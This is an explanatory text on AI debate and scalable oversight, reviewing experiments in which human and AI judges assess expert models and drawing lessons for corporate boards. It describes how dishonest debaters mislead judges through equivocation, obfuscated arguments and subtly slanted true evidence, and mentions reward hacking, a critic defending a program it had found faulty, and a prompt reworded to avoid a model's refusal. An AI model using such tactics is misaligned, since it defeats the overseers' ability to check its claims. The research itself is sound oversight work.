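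In the mock jury experiment by Levett and Kovera, a second expert made jurors doubt both sides. The debate judges could not reject both answers, because they knew that one was right and had to choose between them. A judge who distrusted both debaters could only stay near 50%. A board has no such guarantee, because the officer and the critic may both be wrong.

The researchers read every human session that the judge got wrong, about 25 in each format, and noted the causes. Many sessions had more than one cause. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest expert. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the debater with the right answer missed or misused evidence that was in the story. Judges overlooked a clear argument from that debater in 38% of the mistaken debates. In a third of them, judges ended the debate after one round or as soon as they changed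 their minds, so nobody could reply to the point that persuaded them.

Some of these mistakes are easy to fix. A rule requiring one more round after the judge changes her mind would add little work, and an AI assistant could remind her of a point she had overlooked. Better debaters would miss less evidence, though they would also be better at defending wrong answers. Helping a judge in consultancy is harder, because a more skilful expert would probably hide the evidence better.

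### More persuasive AI debaters

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, repeated the comparison with stronger AI experts. They also used questions about science fiction stories that the judge could not read, and software that verified quotations. Their main expert was GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. For each turn it wrote 16 possible arguments, and a model that could not see the story picked the one it rated most likely to convince the judge. Over three rounds, debaters could write up to 150 words per turn and consultants up to 300.

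The researchers trained 30 hired judges and kept the 21 who agreed most closely with the others and gave the best explanations. In the main test, these judges made 953 decisions about 47 questions. The researchers also ran the comparison with AI judges.

| Judge | No expert | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate again led by about ten points with human judges. This time the lead did not depend on human debaters, and the judges were not from a university debate team. Julian Michael told Quanta Magazine that this group had made the models good enough at debating to get results.

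Khan and colleagues then varied how persuasive the experts were. AI judges decided more accurately when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurately when consultants were. The models were better at arguing for right answers than for wrong ones, and in debate this advantage grew with their skill. The evidence from human judges is more limited. They did worse with two weaker AI debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo, but the questions were also different.

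Human judges of debates were just as accurate when they read a finished transcript as when they could question the debaters after each round. A good opponent may already raise most of what a layperson would think to ask.

In consultancy, judges could often learn the evidence for the other answer only by questioning the expert, and this frequently failed. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge couldn't extract key evidence from an expert arguing for the wrong answer. If a judge asks for contrary evidence and the expert says there is none, the judge can't easily tell whether the expert is hiding something. An assistant that suggested better questions would have the same problem unless it could also look at the source.

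In debate, low confidence was a useful warning that a judge might be wrong. When the researchers excluded decisions in which a judge reading a finished debate was less than 75% sure, they kept 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those.

### Why verified quotations matter

A debater can invent a story as easily as he can describe the real one, so without checked quotations the judge would have two consistent accounts and no way to choose between them. Khan and colleagues tested this with GPT-4-Turbo as both expert and judge. Accuracy fell when the experts could only argue and was highest when they could only quote. Similarly, Parrish and colleagues found that excerpts helped human judges more than arguments did.

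When Khan and colleagues asked judges how they decided, 81% of those who replied said they relied mostly on quotations. Verifying quotations makes it harder to state falsehoods, but a speaker can still mislead by choosing what to quote. In the two sessions on "The Cool War", the same genuine remark misled the judge when there was no opponent to supply the rest of the plot. An opponent with access to the source makes it harder to leave things out.

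An assistant could do something similar for a board by checking each quotation in an officer's paper against the original test report or letter, if somebody gave it the original. The check would prove less than it does in these experiments, where the story determines the correct answer. TSB's officer could have quoted the supplier's letter accurately, and the supplier would still not have been ready.

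### Roger's objection to consultancy

Debate's advantage depends partly on what researchers compare it with. In the usual comparison, a single expert advises the judge and has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Fabien Roger objected in a blog post, *Open consultancy* (2024), that nobody would choose to take advice from such an expert, and argued that researchers should compare debate with open consultancy instead.

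Roger's argument for letting an AI system choose which answer to defend, even if it might try to mislead people, relies on how developers would train it. The system picks an answer and justifies it to a judge. The more convincing the judge finds the justification, the higher the system's reward. If true answers are easier to defend, the system gets a higher reward by choosing them, whatever it would otherwise choose. After training, its choice becomes the final answer and the judge is no longer needed.

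One of Roger's toy models shows how this could even beat debate. Suppose that a judge scores each argument out of 100, and that arguments for true answers average 51 while those for false answers average 49. The scores are also very noisy, with a standard deviation of 20, and the expert cannot predict the noise. In a debate, the judge compares one noisy score with another and picks the right answer only about 53% of the time. In open consultancy, the expert has learned that true answers earn slightly more on average. It therefore chooses the true answer every time. (The numbers here are illustrative, but the structure is Roger's.)

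In the model, true arguments are more convincing even when the judge hears only one side. A commenter on the post disagreed, arguing that an expert could give a layperson a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. The layperson might accept either argument alone and see which was wrong only by comparing them. If a falsehood is more convincing on its own, open consultancy trains the expert to choose it. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better in practice for very capable AI systems, but he thought it was unclear when, and for which tasks, its advantage would start to matter.

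A researcher who had worked on the debate experiments defended the even split. Deferring to an AI that is usually right gives high accuracy without any supervision, whereas starting from 50% makes it easier to see how much a method of supervision adds. The researcher had never meant consultancy as a practical way to get answers, and suggested comparing open consultancy with an equally open form of debate. Michael and colleagues had likewise described consultancy as a worst case, meant to show what would happen if training on human ratings had taught a model to sound truthful while misleading people.

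Roger accepted that the even split made sense for researchers testing whether debate is working. For a company whose officers are usually right, the results from Michael and colleagues allow a rough calculation of what debate would add. Their judges rejected 60% of dishonest consultants' answers and, since overall accuracy was 74%, must have accepted roughly 88% of honest ones. The calculation assumes that the same rates would apply to an officer who made 100 claims, 90 of them sound, and that debate judges would be right 84% of the time about sound and misleading claims alike.

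| Method | Misleading claims rejected | Sound claims rejected | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Question the officer alone | 6 | 11 | 85 |
| Hear a debate | 8 | 14 | 84 |

Debate would catch more of the misleading claims, but it would not produce more right decisions overall, and with either method directors would be right less often than the 90% of the time they would be right by always deferring. Real directors would probably trust an officer with a good record more than these judges trusted a consultant who was as likely to be wrong as right, so they would reject fewer claims, both accurate and misleading. The value of debate would depend on how much harm a misleading claim could do.

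Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested open consultancy with AI judges later in 2024. When only the expert had the article, it chose the right answer 88% of the time. Judges were more accurate overall in open consultancy than in open debate, where one debater chose an answer and the other had to oppose it. But judges in open consultancy mostly followed the consultant whether it was right or wrong, and judges in open debate caught many more of the wrong choices. Kenton and colleagues did not train their experts on the judges' reactions, so they did not test Roger's full proposal.

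### Later experiments

These early experiments showed that debate can help people when an expert has evidence they cannot see. Later studies used harder comparisons and stronger models. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, compared debate mainly with open consultancy, in tests where the judge could see all the material. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used human judges who already held beliefs about the subject. The debaters in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a far more capable model than the 2023 GPT-4.

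The New York University group used the stories again in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024). They trained a small language model to win debates before an AI judge. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points, although the training used no information about which answers were right. Training a consultant to persuade the judge did not produce a similar improvement.

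The researchers also tried double consultancy, in which the judge reads two opposing cases written independently. The AI judge was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% in debate and 68% with a single consultant. Most of debate's advantage therefore came from hearing both sides, and the rebuttals added little. If people respond as this AI judge did, a board that can't arrange a live debate might get much of the benefit from two separately written papers, one for the decision and one against. Both authors would need access to the same evidence.

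## Physics debates before lay judges and the rule of cross-examination

In the New York University debates, a checked quotation could settle a dispute because the answer was in the story. Physics problems offer no similar check. The judge can read the whole problem and still be unable to solve it, because she lacks skill rather than information. Paul Christiano, who had helped propose debate in 2018, and Beth Barnes tried debates on such problems with colleagues at OpenAI in 2019 and 2020. People stood in for future AI systems as the debaters.

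Many of the problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. In one, the reader must say what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because a floating object pushes aside its own weight of water and the cube melts into that same weight of water, since the air weighs almost nothing. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, and the other defended a worse answer with whatever tactics worked.

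The judges had to be careful readers who knew little physics. Barnes and Christiano (2020) report in *Debate update* that the workers they first hired online often judged badly, partly through inattention. They then tested candidates and accepted only those who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. Many company directors would probably meet both criteria.

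The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Whenever a dishonest debater found a way to win, the team changed the rules and tried again. The trials are therefore good evidence about which tactics can work, but they don't show how often typical experts would use them or typical judges would fall for them.

### How dishonest debaters won

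At first the debaters took turns writing short statements. This did not work reliably, even when intelligent, motivated judges spent about an hour on a debate. A dishonest debater could ignore an awkward question, pretend not to understand it or ask a new one. If he spoke first, he could set up the problem misleadingly and then fill in the details with true statements, leaving his opponent to explain why the whole approach was wrong.

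The researchers responded with a stricter structure. Each debater now supported his answer with several smaller claims, and the opponent could object to any of them. Each following round dealt with only one disputed claim, which the debaters again broke into smaller claims, until the disagreement was narrow enough for the judge to decide. This made it harder to change the subject, but a dishonest debater could still equivocate by using a word in one sense at one point in an argument and in another sense elsewhere.

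One of the physics debates was about an iceberg with a pocket of air inside it, floating in a tub. In a simplified version, the tub is full to the brim, the air escapes, and the question is whether water spills over the edge. It does not, but the dishonest debater says that it does and offers two claims:

1. When the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases.
2. If the iceberg's displacement increases, water spills over the edge.

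Displacement is the volume of water that an object pushes aside. Without the trapped air, the ice floats lower, but the extra ice under water takes up only as much room as the air did there. Whether each claim is true depends on whether "the iceberg" includes the air.

| Meaning of "the iceberg's displacement" | Claim 1 | Claim 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Water pushed aside by the ice alone | True | False |
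| Water pushed aside by the ice and the trapped air | False | True |

The debater's argument needs both claims, but no single meaning of his words makes both true. If his opponent attacks the first claim, he says he meant the ice alone. If she attacks the second, he says he meant the ice and the air. Since the next round covers only one claim, he never has to defend both meanings at once. His opponent can try to explain the trick, but she has only a few hundred characters, and the judge may never have heard of displacement. The researchers found that such explanations did not work reliably.

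### Questioning an earlier copy of the debater

Their solution was a rule they called cross-examination. It was meant for AI debaters, which a computer can copy, and it works as follows:

1. When a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of that debater as it is at that moment.
2. The debate continues. Later, the opponent suspects that a word in the statement has two meanings.
3. She asks the saved copy what the word meant. The copy knows nothing about the later debate, including which claim she is thinking of attacking.
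4. She uses the answer to choose her target, and she can quote it to the judge if the debater contradicts it.

In the iceberg debate, she would ask the copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" included the trapped air. If the answer was no, she would attack the second claim, and if it was yes, the first. She could also ask several copies and show the judge any conflicting answers. If a copy refused to answer, she could quote the refusal.

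She could have asked the same question openly in the debate, and that might have been enough for one ambiguous phrase. But an argument may contain dozens of unfamiliar terms, and the judge has no time to hear the debaters define them all. Cross-examination happens out of the judge's sight and takes up her time only when it produces something she needs to know. It also differs from courtroom cross-examination, where the witness hears every question and can often guess where the next one is leading.

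In theory, the rule greatly expands the range of problems a judge can decide. In the original mathematical analysis of debate, a judge with limited time could reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Barnes and Christiano used cross-examination to extend the result to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions have proofs far too long for anyone to read. A debater who must answer through saved copies has in effect committed himself to every line of the proof before he knows which line his opponent will question. However, both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

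A later proposal, *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), uses the same idea without an opponent. The checker saves an AI system's state, asks it one question, restores the saved state and then asks another, so the system's answer to each question cannot depend on the others. In one test, the checker verified computations involving up to 67 million calls to a simple image classifier, and typically made about 76 calls itself. The method requires control of the machine that runs the AI, and it fails if the AI can store information somewhere that the checker does not rewind.

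### When the expert is a person

The OpenAI researchers needed a version of the rule for their own human debaters. In one version, the debaters discussed beforehand how they would answer questions about their terms. If an answer still came as a surprise, they replayed the debate from the point where the disputed term first appeared. In another, each debater had a teammate who saw the debate only up to the disputed statement and then answered the question in the debater's place. This gave debaters a reason to write clear notes about what they meant.

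A director can't save a copy of her chief information officer, but she can make him commit to an answer before he knows how she will use it. At TSB, "ready" could have meant that the supplier had finished its tests or that it expected to finish them. A week before the vote, a director could have asked in writing, "When you say the supplier is ready, do you mean it has finished every test?" If the officer had said yes, she could have asked for the results, and if he had said no, she could have asked why the board should vote before the tests were finished. Either way, he could no longer have used the stronger meaning to reassure the board and the weaker one when somebody asked for evidence.

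An AI assistant could do much of this work by reading the officer's paper, finding the words on which the conclusion depends, and drafting a question about each one that has more than one reasonable meaning. At the meeting, it could compare what the officer says with his written answers. The assistant could do all this without knowing whether the platform works. If the officer replies with a definition so vague that it commits him to nothing, the board should give that term no weight in its decision.

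Separate questioning is closer to the version with teammates. The director could send the officer's paper to his deputy or to the supplier and ask each, without the officer present, what it means by "ready". This works less well than questioning a copy, because colleagues can agree on their answers in advance. Two honest people may also answer differently, especially if neither has thought about the question before, so a difference between their answers is a good reason to ask another question but not proof that someone lied.

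### A flaw that nobody can find

Cross-examination helps when the opponent can find the flaw in an argument. In later trials, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose flaw neither debater could find. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A fairly quick test shows that it is not prime, but finding the smaller numbers that divide it is enormously harder. A dishonest debater who wants to say that it is prime can pick a number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. His opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but she can't tell which. If she guesses, he can split that range in two and make her guess again. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would fool a judge,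 who might understand that finding factors is harder than testing for them. They thought that the physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones.

A debater can build such an argument without knowing where the flaw is. He picks a smaller claim that sounds relevant and would have about a 50% chance of being true even if his answer were wrong. He argues that the claim is true and that it supports his answer, then defends each point the same way. After enough rounds, he has either reached a claim that happens to be true or collected so many false assumptions that he can prove almost anything from them.

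Suppose an argument has 100 steps and fails if any one of them is wrong. In an obfuscated version, one step is wrong and neither debater knows which. A judge who checks ten steps at random has only a 10% chance of finding the flaw. If she began by thinking the argument was equally likely to be sound or obfuscated, and all ten steps turn out to be right, her confidence that it is sound should rise from 50% to only about 53%.

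Listening to the debaters does not help a lay judge much either. Whether the argument is sound or flawed, one debater says it can be trusted, and the other says each step has a small chance of being wrong. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest physics arguments. Less than half of each argument took about 30 steps, and the widest disagreement about any of the final steps was whether its chance of being right was almost 100% or 96%. A layperson can hardly be expected to choose between those figures. Yet if 30 independent steps each have a 96% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 29%.

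An honest expert can't always give the shorter argument, because experts often know things from experience that they can't prove to a layperson step by step. An engineer who has seen many failed migrations may have good reason to be 90% sure that a planned one will fail, and still lose the debate to a colleague with a long and orderly case for going ahead.

It is unclear how common this problem is outside the trials. Barnes and Christiano believed that they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had studied, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. A commenter on their post suggested making both debaters write out their full arguments first, so that each could search the other's for mistakes. The reply was that this would work if the arguments were short enough to write out.

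The arguments that boards hear are usually short enough for an AI assistant to check every step. It could check 100 steps in a few minutes, but it would have to recognise the bad step without objecting to sound ones. An assistant that wrongly objected to 2% of sound steps would raise at least one false alarm in about 87% of sound 100-step arguments.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed a form of debate in which the critic no longer has to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, defends an answer by breaking it into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then picks a claim whose estimate it thinks is wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this process on the chosen claim until they reach one that a person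 can judge directly.

The prover earns rewards for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, and larger errors earn more. It has little to gain from hiding a flaw that it can't find itself. Suppose it offers ten claims, one of which is false, and neither system can identify the false one. The estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks will probably be true, so the estimate will be only ten percentage points too low. If the prover breaks that claim into ten more and hides another flaw in the same way, the next error will be only about one point.

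An honest prover knows which claims are true and can point out the estimator's mistakes. The available reward grows with each round, so a prover that keeps telling the truth comes out ahead when the human finally judges the estimator.

But an estimator can also defeat an honest argument by doubting every part of it a little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success only for an honest prover with a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in how likely the supporting claims are. They measure this dependence with a number, ρ (rho). If each supporting claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. The table applies this to three arguments, assuming that each supporting claim has a 1% chance of being wrong and that the errors do the most damage possible.

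| Argument | ρ | Greatest chance that the conclusion changes |
|---|---:|---:|
| All 100 steps of a proof are right | 100 | 100% |
| A majority of papers support a claim, 50 out of 99 | 50 | 50% |
| A majority of studies find that a drug works, two thirds of them | 4 | 4% |

In the last row, a sixth of all the studies could turn out to be worthless without changing the majority. That sixth is a quarter of the favourable studies, which is where the 4 comes from. In the middle row, one bad paper is enough to change the majority.

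The procedure rejects some true arguments because it cannot tell delicate true arguments from delicate false ones. This may be acceptable when training an AI system, which can learn to look for sturdier arguments, but a board may find it harder to accept. Moving a bank's customers to a new platform is delicate because one failed component can stop people from logging in, and an overseer who rejected every delicate argument might never approve a migration. She can ask for overlapping evidence, such as several tests of the same function by different teams, so that her decision does not depend on any one test. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make a similar point about computer code, where good test coverage can support a conclusion even if no single test is convincing.

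An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. Three of its authors found and fixed the error. The corrected guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so a dishonest prover might still win on a particular one.

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler procedure for the same kinds of problem. The critic either shows that the argument is too delicate, in which case its author loses, or picks a supporting claim to examine. Suppose the author says two thirds of the papers in a field support a conclusion, when fewer than half do. At least a quarter of the papers cited must then be misdescribed or wrong, so a critic who picks one at random has at least a 25% chance of finding a bad one. Ten random picks would miss them all at most about 6% of the time.

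This guarantee applies to each question separately. Li and colleagues also prove that no procedure can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that it can use a person's verdict but has no information about how the person reaches it. Other procedures of this kind would therefore also have difficulty with delicate arguments. An overseer's assistant could easily borrow the method. It would first ask how many of an expert's supporting claims would have to fail before the conclusion did, then check a random sample if the answer is "many".

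Attempts to train AI systems in this way have had mixed results. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models as provers and estimators on questions about long passages. The estimators' accuracy stayed around 60%, and the provers often broke a claim into parts that had little to do with it. Guan and Hou mainly blame a mismatch between the incentives the theory assumes and what language models learn when trained on rewards, and they do not think the results refute the theory. They add that small models and short debates probably contributed, and that they did not test obfuscated arguments directly. Google DeepMind's researchers had more success with another form of debate in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. When they trained a single model on mathematics problems to earn high scores from an AI judge, its scores kept rising while its accuracy peaked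 and then fell. Training with debate could reduce this problem.

### True evidence that points somewhere else

All these rules are meant to get the judge to the right answer. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, argue that a debater can give the right answer, support it with accurate evidence and still influence what the judge believes about something else. In their example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe. It is, and a debater can prove it in several ways. If he wants the judge to blame poor maintenance, he can choose the evidence that hints at neglect and leave out equally good evidence that doesn't. The judge correctly decides that the bridge is unsafe, but she may also form a view about who is to blame, which nobody has debated.

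Barnes and Christiano had encountered a related problem in the physics debates, where a set of true claims could imply a false answer. They let debaters argue about the implication itself by asking which answer was better given everything both sides had said. This helps when the misleading implication concerns the question under debate. It would not help with the bridge, because the honest debater has no reason to dispute a correct verdict.

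Holland and colleagues model this mathematically. In their model, a debater reports a long series of probabilities, and a cross-examiner can challenge any that are clearly wrong. The debater shifts every report slightly in the same direction, for example by saying 61% when his honest estimate is 60%. Each shift is too small to challenge and hardly affects his chance of winning. But over a long debate, the accumulated shifts can reveal a good deal about a matter the judge was never asked to decide.

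The result is weaker than the bridge example might suggest, because it measures how much information the debate reveals about the hidden matter, and that information may be true. If neglect really did damage the bridge, a judge who picks up the hint has learned something. The model does not include a person whose beliefs become less accurate, so experiments would be needed to find out how far real judges would be misled.

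Holland and colleagues propose letting the cross-examiner challenge a pattern across reports as well as a single report. By averaging the errors over the last 100 reports, she can detect a consistent slant a tenth the size of the smallest she could challenge in a single report. The judge has to check more, and the test catches only a slant that stays in the same direction.

An assistant could keep a similar record for a board. One paper that mentions a supplier's faults and omits the bank's own may mean nothing, but if ten papers in a row do this, the board would have reason to ask why. The assistant would need the underlying reports to see what the officer had left out. Within a single meeting, a director can protect herself by noticing when she has drawn a conclusion about something other than the question on the agenda. If a paper on whether the bridge is safe has persuaded her to dismiss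 the maintenance contractor, she should ask separately for the evidence for dismissal and hear from the contractor.

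## Debates about code, where the judge lacks skill rather than access

Computer code is a plentiful source of problems like the physics puzzles, where the judge can read everything and still miss the fault. The right answer is also easy to find, because anyone with a computer can run the program and see what it does.

Researchers at New York University used one short program that looks like the standard method for converting a number to another base. To write 8 in base 3, the standard method repeatedly divides by 3 and records the remainders, which gives 22. This program also records the remainder at each step, but it subtracts 3 instead of dividing by it. It therefore passes through 8, 5 and 2, which all leave a remainder of 2, and prints 222. A judge who can't program can see every line, but she may not know that one symbol matters more than the rest.

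### Two pilots with people who could not program

In 2024, the New York University team showed five people with no programming experience a program, an input and two possible outputs, and asked them which output was right. All five had already judged debates for Khan and colleagues. In each of two pilots, each person judged two debates and two consultancies, with AI models as the experts. The judges could use a search engine but visited fewer than one website per session on average.

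The experts were bad at lying. One program counted the sentences beginning with "I" in the text "Hello world". The right answer was 0. When the judge pressed the consultant defending 1, it started talking about metaphor and abstract logic. In the second pilot, the team used harder problems and switched from GPT-4 Turbo to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. This model refused to help if the instructions hinted at deception, so the team had to remove any explicit request to mislead the judge. They also gave the dishonest expert a doctored line-by-line record of the program running. The expert still made obvious mistakes, and one consultant insisted that 14 was less than 5. The honest experts also made too many mistakes on these harder problems.

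The team then dropped the project. Judges did so well with a lone consultant that debate could improve little on their results, and the researchers concluded that they had not created the situation they wanted to study, in which an expert can exploit a layperson's ignorance. They did not count this as evidence against debate. Each pilot had only ten debates and ten consultancies, so the researchers could have detected only a very large difference.

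The judges' explanations are still informative. One judge worked through the program by hand and needed no expert. Others noticed that an expert had contradicted itself or would not explain a step, which a layperson can do in any field. But one judge decided that a consultant was probably right because it gave the same evidence however she phrased her question, which a well-prepared liar would also do.

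### Weaker models judging stronger ones

Kenton and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the experts and weaker AI models, instead of nonexpert people, as the judges. They tested nine sets of questions, with 128 questions from each. In three sets, only the experts could see an article containing the answer. In the other six, which included mathematics, code, logic and science, the judge saw everything the experts saw. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answered without help.

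| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same as the experts) | Better | Worse |

Debate's advantage over answering alone therefore depended largely on the information gap. When nothing was hidden, debate helped only one judge, GPT-3.5, and the evidence for that was only moderately strong (p = 0.037). Debate did beat consultancy on these questions, but the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, the comparison Roger criticised. When there was an article, every judge did best by reading it. A director who can get the supplier's letter should probably read it before arranging a debate about it.

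In open consultancy, the expert chose the wrong answer on 12% of the questions with a hidden article, 16% of the text questions with nothing hidden, and 29% of the questions with images. Judges mostly followed the expert whether it was right or wrong. Open debate led them to reject many more of the expert's wrong answers, but also somewhat more of its right ones.

Judges were also worse at catching a wrong answer when the consultant had chosen it than when the experimenters had assigned it. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average. If so, experiments that assign wrong answers at random will make overseers look better than they are, because a company's officers are most likely to be wrong about the things that are hardest to check.

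The researchers also read 24 debates that the strongest judge had got wrong. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge itself had made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge did not use that information.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Two years later, Elasky and colleagues looked more closely at when a judge does use such an objection. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* is the technical report, and *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes the same five pairings of models and the same results for a wider audience. The two publications are therefore one set of evidence. All the judges were again models.

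A strong model wrote an answer and defended it. A copy of that model acted as critic and was free to agree with the answer. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the judge saw arguments only from the model that wrote the answer. The code problems came from programming competitions, and a program counted as right if it passed hidden tests. The logic problems were ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

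Elasky and colleagues report error rates that allow a comparison between the judges and the deference baseline. The last column shows how often the critic's own verdict was right. All figures are percentages of answers classified correctly.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Accept every answer | Hear the author | Hear the author and critic | Follow the critic |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7 | 80.5 | 87.9 | 89.4 |
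| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5 | 80.8 | 91.7 | 90.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5 | 69.7 | 80.7 | 78.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7 | 81.9 | 83.1 | 79.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2 | 76.4 | 77.6 | 76.4 |

In the first three pairings, the critic clearly helped the judges tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than just making them more sceptical. With Gemini, for example, the judge wrongly accepted 18.3% of all answers after hearing only the author and 8.3% after hearing the critic too. Wrongful rejections also fell, from 0.8% to none.

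The researchers' preferred measure is macro-F1, which a judge can't raise by accepting everything. If a judge catches *c* wrong answers, misses *m* and raises *f* false alarms, her F1 score for wrong answers is 2*c* / (2*c* + *m* + *f*). Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for right answers. A director who accepts 100 claims, 75 of them sound, has an accuracy of 75% but a macro-F1 of only 0.43, because she catches none of the 25 wrong ones. Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two.

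Elasky and colleagues think the split depends partly on whether the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Being better at solving the problems isn't enough, since the stronger model was better at that in all five pairings. In the two that failed, the critic classified answers about as well as the judge did alone, so it could add little to the judge's assessment.

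The judge must also check what the critic says. When gpt-oss-20B heard only the author, it did some checking of its own in 82% of the cases it judged correctly. When a critic also took part, that fell to 31%, and the judge mostly summarised what the two sides had said. The judges in the first three pairings kept checking. These figures are less certain than the error rates, because another AI model classified the transcripts and nobody has yet compared its labels with a person's.

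Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the gain also depended on how good the judge was without debate. When the researchers replaced the judge in the first pairing with a copy of the stronger model, debate's advantage in macro-F1 fell from 14 points to about 3. Giving the original judge simpler instructions cut it to about 7. In both cases, scores without debate rose while scores with it hardly changed. Debate therefore seems to suit a judge who is clearly worse than the critic at spotting errors but can still check one when somebody points it out. Many directors would be clearly worse than the critic at spotting errors. Experiments with human judges, such as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, can test whether people are better than small models at checking the errors pointed out to them.

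The last column of the table shows that in the first three pairings, the judge could have skipped the arguments, followed the critic's verdict and done about as well. But a judge can only do that safely if she already knows that the critic is good. Elasky and colleagues recommend first testing both critic and judge on a small sample of cases with known answers. A board could do this with old project reports if it knows how the projects turned out.

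A long exchange was unnecessary, since in the first three pairings, judges who read only the critic's opening message reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. When two copies of the strong model instead each wrote and defended a program without seeing the other's, the judge did no better in one pairing and worse in another. In the earlier experiment by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, two separate consultants had worked nearly as well as a debate, but they defended opposite answers to one question. Here, neither author looked for faults in the other's program. A board that commissions a second paper should therefore ask its author to examine the first.

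Critics also raised false alarms. The weakest critic, Qwen3.5-35B, objected to about one correct program in six. In one published example, a stronger critic worked through a correct program by hand, missed a step that reduced a counter, and concluded that the program gave the wrong output. The author pointed out the step, but the critic repeated its mistake. Critics almost never objected to correct answers on the logic puzzles, probably because an invented fault is easier to expose in a grid than in a program that nobody runs.

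### From a long program to one input

A critic is most useful when it replaces the question "Is this program right?" with a much smaller one. One of the competition problems can be pictured as drawing an organisation chart. The program receives a number of people and a target total. Each person's team consists of themselves and everybody below them, and the sizes of all the teams must add up to the target. If no such chart exists, the program must answer "No".

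The program under dispute had more than 80 lines. A judge who had never programmed could still test it as follows:

1. Take three people. If one manages the other two, the teams have sizes 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 5. If they form a chain, the sizes are 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 6. No other chart is possible.
2. Ask the program for three people and a total of 3. The right answer is "No".
3. The program rejects a total only if it is smaller than the number of people or larger than the total for a chain. A total of 3 passes this check, so the program answers "Yes" and draws a chart whose total is 5.

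One input showed that the program was wrong, so the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, did not need to understand the other lines. Without a critic, the judge retraced only the examples in the problem and one trivial case, and accepted the program. After the debate, it tried the failing input and rejected the program.

Elasky and colleagues credit the critic with pointing out the flaw, but their published transcript shows that the critic vouched for the program and the judge chose the input on its own. While preparing its speech, the critic identified a similar input that should fail. It then noted that its instructions forbade it to change position, and argued that the program was correct. An assistant for a board should be free to withdraw its first opinion, or it may defend a claim it has found to be false.

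In another debate, the critic did name the decisive input. The program began with the number 1, doubled it for as long as it was smaller than the input, and printed four times the result. The critic correctly said that the program would fail on an input of 0, where the right answer was 1, but wrongly said that it would print 0. It would print 4, because 1 is already larger than 0 and is never doubled. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, falsely claimed that the program had a special rule for 0 and rejected the objection with 99% confidence.

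Running the program would have settled the debate in less than a second, and *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes a test for AI checkers that includes this step. The checker studies a program and gives a verdict, an explanation and a piece of code that produces one input. An outside system then runs the program on that input and compares the result with that of a program known to be correct, but does not score the explanation. A failure on that input shows that the program is faulty, even if parts of the explanation are wrong.

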